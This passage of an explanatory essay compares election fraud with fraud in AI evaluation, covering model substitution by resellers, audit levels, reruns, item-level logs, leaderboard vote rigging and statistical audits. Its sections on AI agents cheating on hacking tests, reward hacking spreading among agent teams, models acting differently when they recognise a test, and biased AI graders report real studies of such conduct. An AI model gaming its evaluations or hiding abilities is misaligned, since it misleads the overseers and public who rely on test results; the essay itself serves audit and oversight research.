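The protocol doesn't suit tests of AI agents well, because each of an agent's steps depends on the result of the last one, so a developer can't put the answers in a table beforehand. The same is true when a human tester keeps adjusting the questions in response to the model's answers. Both kinds of test are important parts of safety testing, and an auditor would have to protect them in some other way. Language models can also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour without the developer's help, and hiding the questions from the company wouldn't prevent this.

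### Is the audited model the one on sale?

A company could also give the auditor a different model from the one its customers get. Most research on this concerns resellers, which sell access to other developers' models and could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical benchmark through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers.

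Zhang and colleagues point out that these results don't prove the resellers intended to deceive anyone. But anyone who tested "Gemini" through these resellers could have published a false score in good faith. A reseller that passes the check could also switch models the next day.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a check that needs only the text of the replies. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which affect all the replies together, so the check adjusts for this before counting the replies that still seem unusually unlikely. With 200 requests costing less than $0.16, it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper or older model wrote 10% of the replies, it detected this at least 69% of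 the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three, it never detected an older model of the same size.

The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to do this, so the method works for models that anyone can download but not for Claude or GPT. *KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a reseller with the developer's official service. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But if the auditor suspects the developer itself, the official service is no longer a trustworthy reference.

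Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concluded that checking only a model's text output gives limited protection against a provider that adapts to the checks. A provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions can pass any check that relies on them. Classifiers trained to tell a model's replies from those of a compressed version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware.

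Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer and the auditor load the model and the test into a sealed part of a processor that neither of them can look inside. The hardware runs the test and signs a certificate linking the score to digital fingerprints of the exact model and test. A customer who later uses the model on similar hardware can receive proof that the reply came from the audited model. This would stop a company from having one model audited and selling another.

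The prototype used a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times appears to leave out the extra cost of the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses secure graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

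Cryptography might eventually reduce that dependence. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a way to prove that a particular closed model produced a given reply. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the model's weights. But the proof wouldn't show whether the test was any good. A company could also still add instructions or filters around a genuine model unless the proof covers them, and FlashProve-Next is meant to cover hidden instructions.

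### How far an audit relies on the company's word

An audit report is easier to interpret if it states which kinds of deception the auditor could have noticed. Brundage and colleagues try to specify this with their four proposed AI Assurance Levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
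| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box | Obvious gaps in safeguards; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some internal access, documents and interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
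| 4, very high | Continuous; full access, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors mostly trust the company's statements. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If those companies followed this advice, the public would get useful protection against careless work but much less against fraud.

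At higher levels, auditors would depend less on the company's cooperation. Level 4 would use records that reveal any tampering, several audit teams that work separately, and rewards for whistleblowers. At any level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have test environments that the company can't observe. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's material private during tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

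The Volkswagen case suggests that auditors don't always need deep access. The university researchers found the discrepancy without internal documents or help from the company, by driving the cars as an owner would. AI auditors can do something similar by opening ordinary accounts, asking ordinary questions and comparing the replies with those they received during the official audit. This is far cheaper than a level 3 audit, and a company can't prepare for it without treating every customer as a possible auditor. Terms of use can obstruct this kind of testing, as they did for the artist Midjourney banned, so auditors would need permission to run these tests without announcing each one.

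Auditors can't buy an ordinary account for a model that a developer uses only internally, so they depend on the company to show them the right system and logs. Brundage and colleagues thought level 4 might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

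## Where does the comparison fail, given that a tested system casts no vote?

An official who falsifies an election count changes who governs, but a developer that falsifies a benchmark score doesn't change what its model can do, because the score only estimates an ability the model already has. This is the main reason to doubt the comparison between election fraud and evaluation fraud, and several smaller differences follow from it.

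### Running the test again

If officials falsify a count and the ballots disappear, the true result may be lost for good, as it seems to have been in Poland in 1947. A court can order a repeat vote, but voters may have changed their minds, so it can't show how they voted the first time. A model, however, can be tested again after a falsified result because its ability is still there to measure. For example, when Chatbot Arena ranked the public version of Llama 4, readers could see how far its rating was from the advertised one.

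In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode rechecked another impressive score. Anthropic had reported a pass rate close to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden string of characters. The researchers gave the model Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty puzzles and examined the logs to see how it got its answers. It passed 20, but took illegitimate shortcuts on five of them. Under strict instructions not to cheat, it passed 18, including 17 (74% of all 23) without cheating. This doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, because the researchers allowed only one attempt and 30 minutes per puzzle, and a different harness can easily change a score.

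Chance also limits what a rerun can show. A puzzle's result changed between two runs 18.9% of the time, so two honest runs of the same model could differ by about 4 of the 23 puzzles. A developer whose model solved 11 could announce 14, and one rerun probably wouldn't expose it. By a rough calculation, many reruns would lower the smallest detectable exaggeration only from about four puzzles to three, because the published score would still come from a single run. Adding items would help much more, because on a 500-item benchmark with the same instability, chance would explain a gap of only about 4 percentage points, compared with 17 on this one.

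Outsiders can't rerun tests on a model that the developer has withdrawn or never released. A false score for such a model may be as hard to correct as a false vote count. A correction may also come too late for a customer who has signed a contract, or for the public if the false score hid a dangerous ability.

### Who is wronged?

Voiding a valid ballot wrongs the voter even if it makes no difference to the result. In the areas where Poland's authorities struck out the Peasants' Party's lists, voters would have had grounds to complain even if the party had been certain to lose every seat.

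Unlike a voter, a model has no claim to have its answer counted. Dropping the answer may instead wrong people who rely on the score, such as customers and investors, and competitors who lose business because of it. A tester can therefore do things that an election commission can't. If a commission counted a random third of a million ballots to save time, it would know each side's share to within about 0.15 percentage points, but it would deny two-thirds of the voters their say. A tester who runs a random third of a benchmark and clearly reports doing so wrongs nobody.

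Disclosure also helps more in AI evaluation than in elections. Readers could allow for the problems missing from GPT-5's score because OpenAI had listed them, but knowing that their party's list was missing didn't help Polish voters. Still, disclosure only protects people who see it, and many readers of a launch announcement will look at the chart and skip the footnote.

This difference is smaller for safety tests. If a developer hides its model's ability to help with cyberattacks, the eventual victims may never have heard of the test, but like the Polish voters, they could complain that someone had corrupted a procedure meant to protect them. Their complaint depends on the danger they were exposed to, while a voter's doesn't depend on any further harm.

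### Logs instead of a secret ballot

A secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats because nobody can connect a ballot to the person who cast it. Secrecy also makes fraud harder to undo, since officials usually can't pick out false ballots once they are in the box. This is why Turkey's unstamped ballots remain in dispute. A tester doesn't have to protect a model from reprisals and can keep a record of every question, answer and action.

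Those records can be useful long after the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, built a tool to search the logs of its past tests for cheating. On 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a puzzle by finding the solution online, and one of o3 doing so. A tester can remove such passes from old scores, but an election commission that learns of bribed voters can't remove their votes, because it can't tell which ballots are theirs.

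Logs are harder to use than this suggests. The 1,518 runs in the Dreadnode study averaged about 111 messages each. The AI judge that first read them tended to overlook cheating in the longest ones, so Kouremetis and colleagues had to add an automatic search for suspicious patterns and a human review. Some logs are also incomplete. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI couldn't see the full reasoning of two OpenAI models, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote down any reasoning for the actions in question.

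When a developer runs its own tests, outsiders see only the logs it chooses to release. Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold logs, because a published log can reveal the test questions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, explains in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that it keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. This secrecy protects the questions instead of the voters, but it can still leave the public with a total that no outsider can trace.

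### Do competitors watch each other?

A party agent at a vote count wants to catch the other side cheating. AI developers have a similar motive, since each loses business if a rival exaggerates its results, but they have no right to be present when the rival runs its tests.

Rival AI developers have occasionally tested each other's models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. Both companies were looking for harmful tendencies, not checking each other's benchmark scores. The exchange also required both companies' consent, and party agents would be much less useful in an election if the ruling party could refuse to have them.

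Competitors do more to check tests that they share. Examples include OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and the criticism of Chatbot Arena by Cohere staff and others. Researchers from Google and several universities also examined whether people could rig Arena's votes. They warned Arena in August 2024 and helped it strengthen its defences, as described in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Google was competing on the leaderboard, and its researchers did useful work, but they were checking the security of the voting system and didn't observe a count.

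Rivals may also have reasons to keep quiet. A developer that leaves awkward problems out of its own tests can't easily complain when others do the same, and all developers could lose if customers stopped trusting benchmarks. Elections have the same weakness when both sides have something to hide, as may be true in Ghana.

### Election crimes and misleading claims

Falsifying an election count is generally a crime in itself, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. Falsifying a benchmark score is not a general crime, and a false score becomes unlawful mainly because of how the company uses it. In the United States, consumer law bans deceptive claims that would matter to a buyer, and securities law bans false statements that would matter to an investor.

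These rules differ on intent. The Federal Trade Commission generally doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive consumers, whereas a securities fraud case requires intent or at least recklessness. A company could therefore break consumer law through an honest mistake that nobody should call fraud. Someone who invented a score for a free research model, with no customers or investors, might deceive many people without breaking either set of rules. The size of the effect also matters. The 2 points that GPT-5 may have gained from its missing problems could change the order in a ranking, but perhaps not what a reasonable customer would buy.

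Volkswagen pleaded guilty to felonies after cheating on a test that its cars had to pass before it could sell them. Most AI benchmarks have no such legal role, but if governments required a model to pass a safety test before release, a developer that rigged the test would be in a similar position.

Election law is often weaker than it looks because the people who steal an election may control the police and the courts. East German officials received suspended sentences for election fraud only after the regime had fallen. An AI developer, by contrast, doesn't appoint the judge who would hear a case against it.

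### Systems that cheat on their own tests

Unlike a ballot, an AI agent can act during its own test, and some agents obtain the answer in ways the tester didn't intend. AISI calls this cheating if the agent takes a shortcut to its goal by going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule.

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked on hacking tasks had tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic monitor could have missed some attempts, but many of the attempts may have failed. AISI also reads its logs by hand before it publishes a capability score, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has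 raised a published score.

The Dreadnode study found more cheating. It tested 22 models from seven developers under three sets of instructions.

| Instructions about cheating | Puzzles passed | Passes that involved cheating | Average share solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| A request to solve the puzzle legitimately | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| A detailed ban, with automatic failure for breaking it | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

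Without instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, passed no puzzles. But in this condition nobody had told the models not to look up the answers, and their tools included web search. Calling the result "cheating" is fair if it means that the pass doesn't measure hacking ability. The lower two rows are better evidence that models break rules, and their rates are much lower.

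Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating, which counts searching for a puzzle's solution even if the model doesn't find it. Earlier tests may also have included instructions that discouraged cheating. The rate also depends on the kind of task. In a METR study they cite, models cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and over 30% on another.

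When a tested system cheats, subtracting the cheated passes can make its score too low, a problem that has no counterpart in an election. If officials find 11 forged ballots, they can subtract them and get the right total. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles when it had no instructions about cheating, but it cheated on 11 of them, which leaves eight. After a simple request to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20 without cheating on any. A model that copies an answer may have been able to find it without copying.

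### Newer models and teams of agents

The newest models from some developers cheat far less than those from others. In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. According to a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

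These figures mainly compare developers, so they can't show how fast cheating has declined. They also can't be compared with AISI's rates, because the tasks were different. But they suggest that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of making models more capable. In July, AISI similarly found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thought training methods had a lot of influence. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively found that models may also perform differently when they recognise a test.

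Low cheating rates for a single agent may not hold for a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. The instructions may have encouraged cheating by making the visible tests sound like the whole task, but they can't explain the rise from 33% to 94%.

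Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One ballot can't influence the next one in the box, so a random sample of ballots gives an auditor a known margin of error. But agents that read one another's work can fail together, so a test of 256 connected agents may reveal much less about how often such agents cheat than 256 separate tests would.

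### Does "fraud" fit?

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but AISI says its use of the word "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply one. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. After agents acted against real people and organisations during an AISI test, the institute didn't know how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

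Some evidence does point to intent. In eight of the Dreadnode runs, a model referred to the instruction against cheating and then cheated. AISI saw models do the same in their written reasoning. This would be close to a confession from a person, but it is weaker evidence from a model because models often cheat without writing anything about it, so it's unclear how closely the text reflects whatever produced the action. "Cheating" is the better word because it describes what the model did and leaves intent open.

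A model that cheats without instructions is a little like a local activist who stuffs a ballot box without orders from the party. The party benefits but may not know. If its leaders find out and announce the result anyway, they become part of the fraud. Similarly, a developer would commit evaluation fraud if it knew that cheating had raised a score and still published the score as a measure of the model's ability.

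Kouremetis and colleagues looked for checks of this kind in developers' own reports. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all evaluate hacking ability, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic knew of the general problem, because it had excluded cheated attempts from Opus 4.7's software engineering scores. This looks like a missing check. Nobody has shown that any of the four knew its hacking scores were too high, and a motive for inflating them isn't obvious, because a higher score also makes the model look more dangerous.

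### Leaderboards where people vote

People do vote on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, so the objection that a tested system casts no vote doesn't apply to them. Arena hides the models' identities from voters until after they vote, whereas an election hides the voter's identity from officials. Users who work out which model wrote which reply can vote for a favourite regardless of quality.

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each AI model a score chosen to fit the votes, so that if A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, the chance that a user prefers A is

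*e*<sup>*a*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *e*<sup>*b*</sup>).

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1.1, it is about 75%.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) points out that this method behaves like a Borda count, an election system in which voters rank the candidates and each place is worth a fixed number of points. A well-known weakness of Borda counts is that adding a candidate can change which of the existing candidates wins. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer A to B, so A wins a two-way contest. Then C joins, and the 55 rank the candidates A, B, C while the other 45 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

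The Pacific state of Kiribati uses a Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented people there exploiting it by voting tactically and nominating extra candidates. Fleisig and colleagues simulated similar tactics on just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Rigged votes, at most about 10% of the total, raised models by up to 20 places. Combining extra models with questions chosen to suit a particular model raised models by up to 45 places, but only nine gained more than ten.

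Neighbouring Nauru gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The same tactics seem far less effective there. When Fleisig and colleagues adapted this rule to the Arena data, the largest gain from adding extra models fell from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the rule limits extreme gains but doesn't stop small ones.

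Two earlier studies found that smaller changes took fewer votes. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, 696 rigged votes were enough to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 were enough to move the fifth-placed model to first. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could improve a model's rank.

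All of this happened in simulations. In January 2025 Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking, and Fleisig and colleagues deliberately didn't try their methods on live leaderboards. Their main results also assume that a cheat can identify the models, but identification was less reliable for closed models. The number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so 10% of the more than 5 million votes on Arena's main text leaderboard would be more than 500,000. Arena also limits votes and looks for bots and malicious users. But Singh and colleagues note that Arena told developers who could already test variants privately when testing of their models would begin and which aliases the models would have. This might make manipulation easier for a developer than for an outsider.

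Removing votes can matter as much as adding them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that dropping 0.003% of the votes, which would be three votes on a leaderboard with 100,000, could change the top of a ranking. This is the closest match in AI evaluation to voiding ballots in a marginal seat, but someone would have to pick the right three, since losing three at random would almost never matter. Two models that are three votes apart are also practically tied, so a customer who picks the wrong one loses very little, whereas a candidate who loses by three votes loses the whole seat.

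Even here, the votes only produce an estimate of what users prefer, whereas the votes in an election settle the question. Arena has no fixed electorate, and it can delete suspicious votes afterwards or collect new ones. If rigged votes outweigh a user's honest vote, that user has wasted some time but hasn't lost a political right.

### AI models that grade other models

An AI model also votes, in a sense, when a tester asks it to choose the better of two replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that strong models largely agreed with human judges. But GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to establish that models favour their own replies.

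Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made a stronger case in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to recognise their own writing and found that the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own text. Both studies used older models, so the effect may differ in size today.

A model that favours its own answers when grading has the same effect as a counting official who belongs to one of the parties. But this bias can arise without anyone planning it, since a model may rate familiar phrasing more highly. It would be closer to fraud if a developer chose its own model as the grader because it knew the model graded generously, but the bias alone doesn't show that anyone did so.

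AI graders can also make mistakes that few people would. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "null" model, which gives the same reply to every question, won 86.5% of its comparisons on an AI-judged benchmark. The rough election equivalent would be counting a pile of blank ballots as votes for one candidate.

The researchers' own study had a possible conflict of this kind, because the AI judge that looked for cheating, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested. Without instructions about cheating, it was found to have attempted cheating on 17.4% of the puzzles, compared with an average of 33.0%. The judge doesn't seem to have favored its developer, Anthropic, since another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, had the highest rate, 65.2%. The automatic search and the human review should also have caught some of the judge's mistakes. But the researchers didn't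 test the judge separately before the study, so it may still have been somewhat lenient towards its own runs.

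## Which election safeguards carry over to AI evaluation?

Election safeguards that protect the record of the count are the most likely to work for benchmark scores. But they rely on conditions that an AI test may not meet, such as rivals having their own copies of the result and ballots staying the same no matter how often people read them.

### Publishing the result of every item

Copies of the tally sheets let Venezuela's opposition check the national total. The AI counterpart is an item-level log, a file that lists every test item with the model's answer and the mark it received. Readers could use it to find missing items, recalculate the score, or compare two models on the same questions. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both published such logs in August 2025, anyone could have compared GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.1 on the 477 problems both attempted.

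Averages can also hide large differences. Suppose a company sells a compressed (smaller and cheaper) version of a model, and both versions score 80% on the same 1,000 questions. They may have answered the same 800 correctly, or the compressed version may have missed 100 of those and correctly answered 100 that the original missed. Only the results for each question can show which happened.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked for such results in 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None had released them for the tasks the claim was about, although three had done so for other tests. Researchers can fix a study that used too few items by running more, but outsiders can't supply the missing outputs. File size is a poor excuse for withholding them, because the outputs for a benchmark of a few thousand items take up only a few megabytes.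 The sample is small and covers one kind of claim, so other developers may do better.

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a related norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests rely on, what the testers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a score for that part.

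This trail shows whether the test was sound, but checking that the tester added up the results correctly requires an item-level log. A leaderboard needs both, because a company could document its benchmark perfectly and still delete 15 failures from the log.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what the test contained or how anyone had vetted it. For public benchmarks, OpenAI and Anthropic have at least added footnotes warning that models may have memorised some problems, but readers can't adjust the scores unless they know which problems those are and how the model did on them.

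An item-level log is weaker evidence than a tally sheet because the developer writes it alone, and no rival signs it or takes a copy as soon as scoring ends. Like a tally sheet signed only by the ruling party's officials, it can reveal careless or inconsistent figures but not a competent forgery.

If the test questions have to stay secret, one compromise is to publish only each question's number and mark, and show the answers to an auditor in private. The public could then find missing questions and check the total, but would have to trust the auditor that the marks are correct.

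### Rerunning a random sample

A parallel vote tabulation needs only a random sample of tally sheets, so a group with a few hundred volunteers can check a national count. In *Election Forensics*, Mebane (2024) groups this method with risk-limiting audits because both test for discrepancies between the official count and a second one.

Just as election auditors check a random sample of ballots, an outside tester can draw a random sample of benchmark items, run the model on them and compare the result with the published score. Sampling is most useful for agent tasks, which can take hours each. For a short multiple-choice test, the tester may as well rerun every item.

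Suppose a developer reports a score of 70% on a 500-item test, and a tester reruns 100 of the items. The two scores would have to differ by about 8 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the developer has published item-level results, the tester can compare the two runs on the same 100 items. When the model's result changes on only 4% of items between honest runs, a gap of about 4 points is enough. But if it changes on 18.9% of items, as Kouremetis and colleagues found with hacking puzzles, the tester needs a gap of more than 8 points, so the item-level results hardly help.

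Parallel vote tabulation carries over to AI evaluation imperfectly, mainly because rerunning a test doesn't examine the original answers. Observers in a parallel vote tabulation copy down figures for votes already cast, whereas a rerun produces new answers under conditions the tester has to reconstruct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, therefore distinguishes re-scoring saved answers from generating new ones. It documents 72 fields describing how the tests run, and lists cases where its own standardised version had defensible alternatives.

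Testers often don't have enough information to reconstruct those conditions. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* gave papers on agent benchmarks an average of 0.38 out of 1 for disclosure, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the agent papers fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified the test environment by a label whose contents can change. Someone who downloads the "same" environment a year later may get a different one. The audit was a small pilot, and its creators weren't sure they had chosen the right five fields to score.

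A rerun that gives a lower score is therefore a good reason to ask questions but weak evidence of fraud.

### Rechecking the logged answers

A risk-limiting audit examines the original votes. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, explain an efficient version called a ballot-comparison audit. The auditors start with a file that records how the voting system read each ballot. They draw ballots at random, read them by hand and compare each one with the file. If the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, they stop. Otherwise they draw more, and may end up counting every ballot.

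The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop too soon when the reported winner really lost. For a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule is that the audit can stop after *n* ballots if

*n* ≥ [4.8 + 1.4(*o*<sub>1</sub> + 5*o*<sub>2</sub> − 0.6*u*<sub>1</sub> − 4.4*u*<sub>2</sub>)] / *m*

where

- *m* is the winner's margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast,
- *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the file overstated the margin by one vote and by two, and
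- *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers on which it understated the margin by one vote and by two.

With a 2% margin and no errors, the auditors need 4.8/0.02 = 240 ballots. For other risk limits, 4.8 is replaced by 2 × 1.03905 × ln(1/*α*), where *α* is the risk limit and 1.03905 is a small safety factor that keeps one serious error from automatically forcing a full count. At a 5% risk limit this is about 6.23, so the auditors need about 311 ballots for a 2% margin. The formula in the course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* is slightly more exact and gives 310.

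If no errors appear, 311 ballots are enough whether people cast 10,000 votes or 10 million. At this margin, the auditors need about 70 more ballots if the file shows a vote for the winner but the ballot is blank, and about 350 more if the vote was really for the runner-up.

The same rule could check whether one model beat another by 2 points on a 500-item benchmark. The auditor would draw items at random and regrade both models' saved answers. An error on one item can change the lead by at most two marks, just as a misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes. But 311 random draws would include about 230 different items, nearly half the benchmark, so the auditor would save little work. The audit would also confirm only that the first model led in that run, and a 2-point lead can easily be luck.

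### How many answers should an auditor recheck?

It is usually more useful to ask whether anyone altered the marks. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, give a formula for this. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of the records, the number an auditor must check to have a probability *c* of finding at least one is

ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *f*).

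If a developer altered 2% of its item scores, rechecking one item at random would have a 98% chance of missing the alterations. Rechecking 149 random items would have a 0.98<sup>149</sup>, or 4.9%, chance of missing them all, and so a 95% chance of finding at least one altered score.

This formula assumes the auditor may draw the same item twice. An auditor who never repeats an item needs fewer checks, especially on a small benchmark. The last column below uses the formula that Aslam and colleagues recommend for sampling without repeats.

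| Share of scores altered | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one, repeats allowed | The same on a 500-item benchmark, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 28 |
| 5% | 59 | 56 |
| 2% | 149 | 129 |
| 1% | 299 | 225 |

The auditor can recheck fewer items by considering the developer's motive. A developer that wants a higher score will turn failures into passes, so there's little point in rechecking the failures. If the log shows 350 passes on 500 items and 10 of them are false, rechecking 90 random passes gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one false pass. In a test for dangerous abilities, where the developer would prefer a low score, the auditor should recheck the failures instead.

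Auditing a fixed percentage of results is a poor rule. California requires counties to hand-count the ballots from 1% of precincts. Rechecking 1% of a 500-item benchmark would cover only five items, and if someone had altered 2% of the scores, the check would have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. The MIT Election Lab paper on election auditing says that US states don't seem to have chosen their percentages by any rigorous standard.

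### Why the auditor needs the original answers

Aslam and colleagues assume that every check gives the right verdict. Regrading a saved answer with a program comes close to this, but rerunning the model doesn't. If the model's results naturally change on 4% of items between runs, 149 reruns will produce about six mismatches without any fraud. Altering 2% of the scores would add only about three more, and the auditor couldn't tell which mismatches came from the alterations.

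Elections have some of this noise too. Aslam and colleagues cite recounts in New Hampshire, where the hand count typically differed from the machine count by 0.5–1%. In AI evaluation, the problem is worst when another AI model does the grading, because it may mark a borderline answer differently the second time. Even a clear mismatch may come from a fault in the grading program. The sensible response is to regrade the whole log, as election auditors move to a full hand count, and then find out why the marks differed.

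Regrading can miss a forged log. It exposes a developer who changes a mark from "wrong" to "right" but leaves the model's answer alone, but if the developer also replaces the answer with a correct one, the auditor could regrade all 500 items without finding anything. Recounting the paper ballots at Vlasikha would have failed for the same reason if, as the evidence suggests, somebody had already swapped them. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots.

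The audit of the November 2011 election in Merced County, California, included precautions that AI auditors could copy. Before drawing the sample, the auditors put their file of ballot readings on a website so that anyone could check that it didn't change. The four people present then each contributed two digits to a starting number, and a public formula used that number to select the sample, so no single person could steer the choice. The auditors examined 198 of 7,120 ballots, and all 198 matched the file.

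An AI developer could similarly commit to its log before the auditor draws the sample, as companies do in Godinot and colleagues' protocol, but it could have forged the log before committing to it. To prevent that, someone else would have to run the test, or the developer would need secure hardware that signs the results, like the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues.

A developer might also run the test five times and hand over the genuine log of the best run. Before a risk-limiting audit, election officials have to account for the number of ballots. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for an auditor to compare the number of runs a developer reports with the developer's computing records, which requires access to those records.

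### Looking for fraud in the published numbers

Statistical forensics appeals to outsiders who can't see ballots or logs because they can use it to look for unusual patterns in published figures. A simple example is the last-digit test. In honest counts from many polling stations, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the last place about equally often, and people who invent numbers are bad at imitating this.

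In *Detecting election fraud*, Mack and Stoetzer report a laboratory experiment on this test. They gave 104 people genuine results from 90 polling stations in Canada's 2008 federal election and asked them to falsify the figures so that a chosen party won. The participants had a financial incentive to be inconspicuous. They did avoid zeros and fives, but the test caught only 21% of the manipulations. When the party had to win by no more than 5 points, it caught one of 26, about as many as a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest elections would flag by chance.

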